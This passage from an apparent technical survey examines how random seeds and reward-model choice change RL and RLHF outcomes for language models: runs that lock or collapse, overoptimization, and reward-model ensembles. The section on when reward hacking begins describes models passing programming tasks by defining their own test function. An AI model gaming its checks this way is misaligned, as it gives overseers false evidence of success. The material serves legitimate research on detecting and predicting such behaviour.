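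Format reward doesn't fully explain the result, however. A run that learned only the format would also average 0.1 on its training problems, and its training curve should fall below that of a run that solves some of them. Since the curves nearly coincide, the unsuccessful run may have answered training problems correctly in a way that didn't carry over to new ones. For example, it could have memorized answers, because training went through the same problems ten times. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early checkpoints sometimes fall into a distinct failure mode, but they don't identify its cause.

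The failures occurred on some seeds for checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and had disappeared by 10 billion. For the affected checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs. The rise to 18% is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can work this early in pretraining, but a developer should expect less from a single run.

### Runs that lock at zero success

The seed had a larger effect in Wang (2026), *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which trained Qwen3 language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. The model had up to 50 steps to complete a task and received a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. In one configuration, each update also trained the model to correctly describe what it would observe next, using a supervised objective separate from the reward.

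Wang ran this configuration with three seeds on the 8-billion-parameter version. One run reached a success rate of 34%, fell to zero between steps 15 and 20, and then failed every game in 27 consecutive evaluations. Its responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36 and became almost deterministic. Another run also scored zero at three evaluations between steps 20 and 30, but it recovered and finished at 85.0% in a test of 140 games, the study's best result for a model trained on correct descriptions. The third run was ahead of both at 71.9% before it fell to zero around step 85 and stayed there. A model trained without the extra objective scored 45.0%.

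If the two locked runs count as zero, the three scores average 28 with a standard deviation of 49, but one run nearly doubled the baseline and the other two were useless.

According to Wang, a run that fails every game can get stuck because the success reward no longer contributes to the updates, while the supervised objective keeps changing the weights. The run that recovered may still have been able to succeed occasionally. Its three zero scores came from 96 games, and a policy that succeeds 2% of the time would have a 14% chance of failing all 96. The run with 27 zero scores failed 864 games in a row, which makes even a 0.5% success rate unlikely.

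Wang also trained three related models with 8 billion parameters, each with one seed, and none locked:

- One learned correct descriptions paired with the wrong situations, and scored 79.3%.
- One used the same prompt without the extra objective, and scored 52.1%.
- One gave the extra objective half the weight, using the seed of the run that had locked first. It averaged 65.1% over its last six evaluations.

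This might suggest that correct descriptions at full weight cause the lock. Wang calculates that if the two models with an extra objective had the same one-in-three chance of avoiding the lock as the original runs, both would avoid it only 11% of the time. But Wang cautions that six samples are enough to describe two outcomes, not to estimate how often each occurs. The calculation treats the one-in-three chance as known, although it comes from just three runs, and two locked runs out of three are compatible with a true lock rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. If two of six runs lock for reasons unrelated to the configuration, both will be among the original three 20% of the time.

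At 4 billion parameters, the same objective didn't split the runs into different outcomes. Three seeds finished with success rates of 68.6%, 57.9% and 52.1%, all above their matched baselines. Their success rates jumped at very different times, around steps 25, 70 and 100. A researcher who stopped at step 50 would have seen one run that had learned the task and two that hadn't, and might have concluded that the difference was permanent. Training for long enough can show whether it is. Early success can also be temporary, as in the run that locked at step 85 after reaching 71.9%.

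#### When every run fails

Moving the prediction objective into the reward removed the seed's influence on whether training failed. Wang rewarded the model for improvements in its predictions, with a small weight $\lambda$, and all eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual normalization collapsed. They included models of three sizes. In a group where every attempt fails the task, the attempts differ mainly in their prediction score $s$, and the advantage is approximately

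$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\bar s$ is the group's average and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. The weight cancels, just as the size of the format reward did. Reducing $\lambda$ tenfold therefore didn't help. The model drifted toward situations it could predict, succeeded less often, and so produced more groups in which prediction was all that mattered. Without division by the standard deviation, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 52.9% instead of 0.7%. The seed could still affect when a run collapsed, but every run was under the same pressure.

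### Three seeds that collapse together

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the seed is not decisive. Asynchronous training saves time by letting one copy of the model generate responses while another learns from them. The generating copy becomes outdated until it receives new weights, which happened every 32 updates in the seed experiment. Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, with three seeds at each of four learning rates.

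| Learning rate | First collapsed batch, all three seeds | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 10 | 320 |

The runs with all three seeds collapsed at the same time, and before that their average rewards in each batch differed by at most 0.02. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, all three also had the same partial drop in reward one batch before the collapse. At four lower learning rates, all three trained for 500 updates without collapsing.

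Song and colleagues explain the agreement by separating each update into a systematic part and random noise. Outdated responses bias the update, and the bias can reinforce the movement that caused it, so the weights keep drifting in one direction. If the drift has speed $v$ per unit of learning rate $\eta$ and training fails at a distance $R$ from the starting weights, the collapse comes after

$$t \approx \frac{R}{v\eta}$$

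updates. This fits the table, where the product of learning rate and updates is always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The seed affects only the noise, which partly cancels from one update to the next. The drift grows in proportion to $t$, but the noise grows only with $\sqrt{t}$. If the two were equally large in a single update, the noise would amount to 18% of the drift after 32 updates and 6% after 320.

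The timing is less precise than the identical rows suggest, because the generating copy changed only every 32 updates. At the highest learning rate, the seeds could have failed at different points in the first 32 updates and still have matched. The agreement is most informative at the lowest rate in the table, where all three runs must have failed between updates 289 and 320. Song and colleagues also list measurements that would test their mechanism, such as whether the drift keeps its direction, but present these as future checks.

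Song and colleagues' explanation assumes that every seed drifts the same way. If an early random difference can change the direction, as in the cascading effect, the noise no longer cancels. The result therefore shows that a strong common pressure can make the seed nearly irrelevant, but not that seeds rarely matter. Even in this setting, the seed might decide the outcome near the boundary between stability and collapse, which lies between learning rates of $8 \times 10^{-8}$, at which all three seeds remained stable, and $10^{-7}$, at which all three collapsed. They tested no rate in between.

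### When reward hacking begins

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting an error in the reward instead of doing the task. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before training, when hacking would take over. They used GRPO on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model define the function that tested its own program. A program earned the same full reward whether it passed the real tests or only the model's own. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hacked.

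Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model ten times under each of eight recipes, which differed in learning rate, problem order and number of responses per problem. Each recipe fixed the order of the problems, so its ten runs differed mainly in the responses they sampled. The onset still varied considerably. When they split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the median onsets of the two groups differed by an average of 23.5%. The average difference was 8.8% when easy problems came first, but 44.5% when the problems that the starting model hacked most often came last.

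SimHack therefore predicts a distribution of onsets for each recipe, not the onset of a particular run. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, hack it or do neither. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities, then updates them using rules estimated from ten real runs of a smaller model. The median onset across 100 simulations of each recipe was wrong by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for the median of five real runs. The median of only five runs is noisy, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

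Both averages include a recipe for which both methods had zero error. This recipe had the lowest learning rate. Deng and colleagues assigned the last training step to any run that didn't reach the threshold, so the zero error probably means that few or none of this recipe's runs reached it. Without this recipe, the simulator still does better, with an average error of 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the other method. The results support using the simulator to compare recipes, but they don't show that anyone can predict which seed will start hacking first.

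When training stops at a fixed step, these differences in timing can leave some finished models with the behavior and others without it. If the onset varies between steps 150 and 250 across seeds, a single run that stops at step 200 without showing the behavior is poor evidence that the recipe is safe.

### Conditions that favor separate outcomes

Seeds seem more likely to produce different behaviors when success depends on something the model rarely does at first. Bansal and colleagues' results recovered by 10 billion tokens of pretraining, which fits this pattern. Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking starts sooner with more sampled responses per problem also fits, as the earlier calculation for a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would suggest. But rarity alone doesn't determine the result, since Deng and colleagues also found that a model that hacked more often at the start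 could take longer to reach the onset. When Bansal and colleagues trained on problems that their model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, final accuracy was similar with 5 and 64 responses per problem. Rarity may affect the timing more than the final behavior when the model can already solve some problems.

A weak starting model adds to the risk because it has few correct responses to reinforce. The risk probably depends on the model's ability at the particular task rather than its size. Wang's models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had almost the same baseline, 44.1% and 45.0%, yet only the larger one locked under the supervised objective, so a larger model evidently doesn't rule out separate outcomes.

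The relative payoff of competing strategies may matter as well. Suppose a model uses strategy A with probability $p$ and strategy B otherwise, and becomes better at whichever it practices. Let A succeed with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$ and B with probability $0.2 + 0.6(1-p)$. A's advantage is then

$$0.6(2p - 1)$$

which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Training strengthens the better strategy, so a run that happens to use A 55% of the time tends to move toward A, while one at 45% tends toward B. If A has a constant extra advantage of 0.3, the dividing point falls to $p = 0.25$, and a run that starts at one half needs a lot of bad luck to end with B. With an extra advantage of 0.6 or more, the dividing point disappears and training favors A from every starting point.

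This invented model can produce either pattern. If two strategies earn similar average rewards, early luck decides between them, but if one earns much more, different seeds lead to the same strategy. The average depends on how often a strategy works as well as its reward when it does. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, a hack and a correct solution earned the same reward, but a hack could succeed on problems that the model couldn't solve. They suggest that saving the difficult problems for last may speed up hacking because fewer correct solutions then compete with it.

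Larger batches reduce sampling noise but don't reliably prevent runs from diverging. Wang used only 32 attempts per training step, compared with Song and colleagues' 2,048 responses, which could help explain why Wang's runs diverged and theirs didn't. Yet Bansal and colleagues sampled 16,384 responses per batch, and some of their seeds still failed.

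## Reward models that agree on test data and disagree on the optimized policy's outputs

In most of the experiments described so far, all runs of a configuration used the same reward, whatever their seed. In RLHF the reward comes from another trained network, so changing that network's seed changes which responses score highly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, and Huang and colleagues found that this accuracy barely varied between seeds. Reward models with equal accuracy can still score an optimized policy's responses differently.

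### Many models fit the same preferences

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. Held-out accuracy predicts performance on more data from the same source, but models with the same accuracy can behave differently on other data. An arbitrary choice such as the seed can determine which of these models a developer gets.

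Preference data can easily leave this kind of gap. Suppose annotators prefer summaries that cover more of a post's main points, and that these summaries also happen to be longer. Let $c$ be a summary's coverage and $l$ its length, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the two are equal in every summary in the data. Then every reward model of the form

$$r = wc + (1-w)l$$

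gives the same scores on the training and test pairs, whatever the value of $w$. A padded summary with $l = 3$ and $c = -1$ gets −1 from the model with $w = 1$ and 3 from the model with $w = 0$. The test pairs contain no such summary, but a policy that trains against the second model has a strong incentive to write one. In real data the two features would only be correlated, so the pairs would favor one value of $w$, perhaps weakly.

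D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favor the wrong model. If annotators chose longer summaries regardless of content, every accurate reward model would reward length, and retraining with a new seed would reproduce the fault. To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the seed, then run stress tests on behavior that ordinary test data don't cover. If the results vary across models, the procedure is underspecified; if all the models do equally badly, the data or the task is the more likely cause. They found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

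Optimizing a policy against a reward model stress-tests the reward model, because optimization moves the policy toward responses that are rare in the preference data.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues applied this approach to 25 reward models per task and model size, using five reward-training seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. The models were T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), answering as a helpful assistant (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). The first two tasks used preference pairs, and the third used single examples labeled for whether one text follows from another.

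Accuracy varied little among the 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points, on XSum/NLI, where mean accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 91.3% depending on size. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned policy and recorded which one each reward model scored highest.

| Task | Parameters | Test accuracy, mean ± SD | Same choice among 16, different pretraining seeds | Same choice among 16, same pretraining seed |
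|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 45% | 70% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 39% | 65% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 40% | 57% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 41% | 62% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 41% | 58% |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 44% | 55% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses 55% to 61% of the time. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models agree much more often than chance, but swapping one for another of equal accuracy would still change most of the system's outputs. Larger reward models weren't more alike, and on both tasks, agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell as size increased.

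These figures may overstate the practical difference, since two reward models can give their highest scores to different responses that are almost equally good. The scores are more informative because they show how much lower one model rates the other's top response.

### Why choosing by score also selects errors

Suppose a reward model's score for a response is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e$ is the model's error. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this model and show that the average quality of responses with a given score is

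$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. If both are 1, half of any score above the average is error.

The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The candidates' scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner scores about 3.3 on average, with quality and error each contributing about 1.65. The average error over all 64 candidates is zero, but a response with a positive error is more likely to win. The best of several trained agents scores lower in a second test for the same reason. A reward model without errors would choose a response with an average quality of 2.3, so the errors both inflate the winner's score and lead to a worse choice.

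A second reward model with the same score variance gives the winner an average score of

$$\mathbb{E}[s_2 \mid s_1] = \rho\, s_1$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If their errors are independent, only quality is common to both, $\rho$ is 0.5, and the second model gives the winner about 1.7. If the two models share half of their error variance, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the second score is about 2.5. The winner's true quality is 1.7 in both cases. The part of the error peculiar to one model (idiosyncratic error) disappears on average when another model rescores the response, but the part the models have in common (shared error) remains.

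Choosing responses by their scores is riskier when some scores are less reliable than others, because a response with a highly uncertain score is more likely to get a large positive error. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulate a choice among three responses where the worst has the most uncertain score. In 39% of their simulations, a policy that follows the estimated scores does worse than choosing uniformly at random.

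The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s/\lambda}$, up to a constant. If scores under the original policy are normal with variance $v = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2$, this shifts their mean by

$$\frac{v}{\lambda} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\lambda}$$

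at a KL divergence of $v/(2\lambda^2)$. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the gain in quality and also doubles the gain from error. A weaker penalty therefore produces better responses in this model, but the reward model overstates the improvement by a larger amount.

### The measured gap between reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues had other reward models rescore the responses each reward model chose. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, an average response scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that chose it, 2.63 according to models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 according to models with different pretraining seeds. The gain over an average response was therefore 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with different ones.

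The normal model predicts that these percentages don't depend on the number of candidates, and for these reward models they hardly did. From 2 to 64 candidates, reward models with different pretraining seeds always confirmed 76% of the gain, and those with the same pretraining seed confirmed 89% or 90%. The normal model also predicts that two reward models prefer the same one of two responses with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. For correlations of 0.76 and 0.89, this gives 77% and 85%, close to the observed 78% and 86%. Between 2 and 64 candidates, sampling more increases the absolute gap in proportion to the gain, without making the reward models less correlated.

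If these percentages are treated as correlations, the score variance can be roughly divided into three parts. The part common to all models is the correlation between models with different pretraining seeds. The part due to the pretraining seed is the extra correlation between models that share one, and the rest is due to the reward-training seed. The table uses the largest number of candidates for each task, 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness, and assumes that all reward models of a given size have the same score variance.

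| Task and size | Common to all models | Pretraining seed | Reward-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 81% | 8% | 11% |

The share due to the reward-training seed rose with model size on both tasks. At 3 billion parameters it was about as large as the share due to the pretraining seed, so reward models trained from the same pretrained model aren't interchangeable. Three sizes are too few to show that the trend continues in much larger models.

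The common part includes shared error as well as quality, and agreement between reward models can't separate the two. If quality and error had equal variance, as in the example with 64 candidates, a correlation of 0.76 between models with different pretraining seeds would mean that they share about half of their error variance. Models with the same pretraining seed would share about 77%.

Test accuracy also suggests that the models' errors overlap. The 3-billion-parameter TL;DR models matched annotators' choices 71.4% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models would agree on 59% of pairs ($0.714^2 + 0.286^2$), but models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 78%. The comparison is rough, because the 78% comes from newly sampled responses rather than test pairs, and because an annotator's careless choice counts as an error for every model that picked the better response.

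### When optimization makes responses worse

The year before Eisenstein and colleagues' study, Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, held out a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models (the proxies), with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

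The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance, these formulas fit the change in gold reward for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2.5$ with a gain of 1.25. This peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

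One of their examples used a proxy with 12 million parameters and a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Of 100, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The decline in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

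Normally distributed errors can't explain this decline, because in the formula for $\mathbb{E}[q \mid s]$ average quality always rises with the score, although more slowly. Gao and colleagues point this out and attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer predict quality well.

A rare but large error is enough to produce such a decline. If 1 in every 1,000 responses in the earlier example had a flaw that raised its score by 10 but left its quality at the average of 0, there would be a 6% chance that a flawed response would win among 64 candidates, and the winner's average quality would fall only from 1.66 to about 1.55. With 1,000 candidates, the chance would be 63% and the average quality about 0.8. With 5,000, the chance would be over 99% and almost all of the gain would be lost. A test set of a few hundred pairs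 would probably contain no more than one flawed response, so the flaw would hardly affect test accuracy. If different seeds produced reward models with different flaws, the models could have the same test accuracy while the outputs of policies optimized against them differed greatly.

Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold reward. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, even when they differ in size and amount of data. This could still be consistent with underspecification, because most points in that comparison are averages over several seeds, and equal loss could predict the average result while individual models vary. Gao and colleagues warn that their synthetic setup might not transfer to real preferences because reward models may be substantially correlated. The proxies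 and the gold model all belonged to the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared errors that the gold score would have counted as quality.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than it is for this exact formula.

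Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. They explain this by treating optimization as choosing the best of many normal draws. A dataset of $M$ pairs contains information on at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

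Going from 600 to 300,000 pairs raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and both fitted much better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. More preference data should reduce underspecification, since fewer models will fit it, but these diminishing returns suggest that collecting more of the same data may be an expensive way to do so. Aouad and colleagues measured quality rather than agreement between seeds, so applying their result to underspecification is an inference. They used the same initialization and order of pairs when comparing clean and noisy labels, so seed differences did not affect that comparison.

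### Growing disagreement during RLHF

Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies with PPO for 20,000 steps against single reward models, at five KL penalty strengths. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model, which matched annotators on 79.5% of test pairs.

| KL penalty $\lambda$ | 220-million reward model | 770-million reward model | 3-billion reward model |
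|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 made the policies trained against the smallest reward models much worse, even though they scored higher on their own training objective. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the evaluator's score was still rising at the weakest penalty, except on Helpfulness, where it peaked at 2.32 with a penalty of 0.025 and fell slightly to 2.25 at 0.01. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it probably shares some of their errors. Scores from a separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more overoptimization than the T5 evaluator's scores did.

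Eisenstein and colleagues measured disagreement during training by sampling five summaries per prompt every 2,000 steps and having pairs of reward models rank them. The rank correlation fell as training progressed, and it fell most when the penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same one.

The normal model doesn't predict this fall in correlation. Multiplying probabilities by $e^{s/\lambda}$ shifts a normal distribution of scores without changing its variance, so the correlation between two reward models would stay the same. One explanation may be that the reward models disagree more about unfamiliar responses, as underspecification would predict. Another may be that the policy's responses become more alike. If the score variance shared by both models shrank from 0.76 to 0.19 while the variance specific to each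 stayed at 0.24, the correlation would fall from 0.76 to 0.44 even though neither model had become less accurate. Ranking a fixed mixture of early and late responses at every step would help distinguish these explanations. The falling evaluator scores suggest that unfamiliar responses are at least part of the cause.

A weak penalty matters here mainly because it lets the policy move further. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the strength of the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

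### Ten scoring layers on one network

Banerjee and colleagues report that ten reward models trained on the same preferences gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) had already described the experiment in *Towards Reliable Alignment*. The ten models share almost all their parameters, although both papers call them independently trained.

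The researchers trained one reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, until its loss reached 0.3. They then added nine scoring layers alongside the original, froze the rest of the network, and continued training only the ten layers, which have 2,048 weights each (20,480 in total). All ten layers received the same internal representation of each response and differed only in how they turned it into a score. The experiment therefore leaves out most of the variation that fully separate training would produce, including any from pretraining.

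The disagreement among the ten layers may also include variation that longer training would remove. Fitting a scoring layer while the rest of the network is frozen is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck at separate low points of the loss. With enough data and training, the ten layers should converge on nearly the same weights. They trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and decayed. The optimizer, a version of Adam, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by at most about 0.01 over the whole run. A common default draws the starting weights of a layer this size from between −0.022 and 0.022. If the researchers used that default, much of the disagreement may be left over from the random starting weights, and it would be weak evidence that the preferences were ambiguous.

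Across four sets of test prompts, the ten scores for a preferred response had a variance of about 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7. Whether this disagreement affects rankings depends on how much scores vary between responses to the same prompt. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20, a disagreement of 2 points will rarely change their order, but if it is also 2, the layers will often rank the responses differently.

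Part of the variance could also come from constant offsets, which add the same number to all of a model's scores and so leave its preferences unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues removed these offsets by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score. The variance of this difference was also substantial, so the layers differ in more than a constant. But the effect on rankings depends on the average difference. With a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of layers would reverse the order if the average difference were 1, and almost none would if it were 10. The percentages of gain from Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models avoid this problem because dividing one gain by another cancels the units.

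### How much of a policy's variation comes from its reward model

The noise from randomly sampled responses changes with every batch and partly cancels over many updates, but a reward model's idiosyncratic error persists because the model stays the same for the whole run. If the model overrates a certain style, every batch that contains this style pushes the policy toward it. Larger batches reduce the sampling noise but not the reward model's error. A small difference between two reward models could therefore affect the final policies more than its share of the score variance suggests. It could also affect them less, if both models overrate the same easily learned feature and training moves both policies toward it.

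The variance of policy quality $Q$ across complete RLHF runs has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Q) = \text{Var}_R\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid R]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[\text{Var}(Q \mid R)\bigr]$$

The first is the variance in average quality across reward models $R$, and the second is the average variance among policies trained against the same reward model. Measuring both requires a crossed design, such as five reward models with five PPO runs each.

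Three experiments measure parts of the variance in RLHF, but none gives the reward model's share of the total. In the best-of-n experiment, the reward models ranked the same sampled responses, so all of the disagreement in their choices came from the reward models. Huang and colleagues changed the seed at every stage after pretraining, which measures the total spread but can't show how much each stage contributes. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO against the average of their ten scoring layers, as a baseline for a training method that takes uncertainty into account. Although the reward was identical in every run, the policies' scores from a separate reward model averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and 29% of the policies did no better than the starting model. Random variation in PPO and in testing can therefore be large even with a fixed reward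 model, at least for a model as small as GPT-2.

That share matters for deciding which runs to repeat. Suppose reward models contribute a standard deviation of 2 points and PPO contributes 1, so complete runs have a standard deviation of 2.2. A researcher who runs PPO ten times against one reward model will see a spread of about 1 point and calculate a standard error of 0.3. But the standard error is 2.0 if the result is used to estimate the recipe's average quality across newly trained reward models, because all ten runs share one reward model's errors. Training ten reward models and running PPO once against each would reduce it to 0.7. This requires nine more reward models, which may take little compute compared with the PPO runs.

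## Combining several reward models: the argument, the methods and the results

A developer who has trained several reward models can also use them together. An ensemble scores every response with each of its members and combines the scores into a single reward. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Every reward model overrates some responses.
2. Different reward models overrate different responses.
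3. When one member overrates a response, most of the others don't, so averaging shrinks the error and the spread of the scores reveals it.
4. A policy trained on the combined score therefore gains less from exploiting any one member's errors.

Overoptimization against single reward models shows that each one makes errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explicitly assume that these errors differ between models, which is much less certain.

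How much an ensemble can help depends on this assumption. If part of each model's error is shared, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the rest is idiosyncratic, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{k}$$

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 64 responses, quality and error both had a variance of 1, and a single reward model chose a response with an average quality of 1.66. Five models with independent errors would raise this average to 2.14, out of a possible 2.34. If the models share half of their error variance, five of them would raise it only to 1.85, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.91.

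*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explicitly assumes that each reward model is an independent draw from one distribution, such as the result of a separate training run, and derives how fast the average of these models converges. The average approaches the mean of the distribution, which equals the true reward only if errors cancel out over all possible runs, and an error that every run learns doesn't cancel.

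### Putting the scores on a common scale

Because Bradley-Terry training fixes only score differences, each reward model can have its own offset $C(x)$ for each prompt $x$. The offset doesn't affect how a single model ranks responses to a prompt, but it can distort an ensemble's ranking. Suppose an ensemble scores each response by the minimum across three models. Two models give response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0. The third rates B slightly higher and has an offset of −10, so it gives A −10.2 and B −10.0. Both minimums come from the third model, so the ensemble ranks B above A regardless of the other two models' scores.

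The median has the same problem if the offsets are far apart, because it always comes from the model with the middle offset. Large offsets also dominate the standard deviation, which hides any real disagreement between the models. The mean avoids these problems because the offsets add the same amount to the average score of every response to a prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom with an extra term in the reward model's training objective:

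$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{reg}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y^- \prec y^+ \mid x)\right] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The paper's printed formula adds the second term, but training maximizes this objective, so the penalty has to be subtracted. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 sum to 202 and incur a large penalty. Lowering both by 101 gives 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the penalty and leaves the difference unchanged. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the offsets stay small on new prompts only if the model generalizes well. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as those for XSum/NLI, have no arbitrary offset and need no correction.

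### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose five reward models, already on a common scale, give response A scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, and response B scores of 6.0, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.10 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.90 | A |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.14 | A |
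| Mean minus half the variance | 1.99 | 0.18 | A |

Only the mean prefers B, and it does so because of a single score. Without the 6.0, B's average would be 1.1.

The rules differ in how many members have to overrate a bad response before it can win. With five members, the median resists up to two inflated scores, and the minimum resists up to four. But under the minimum, a single model that underrates a good response can block it.

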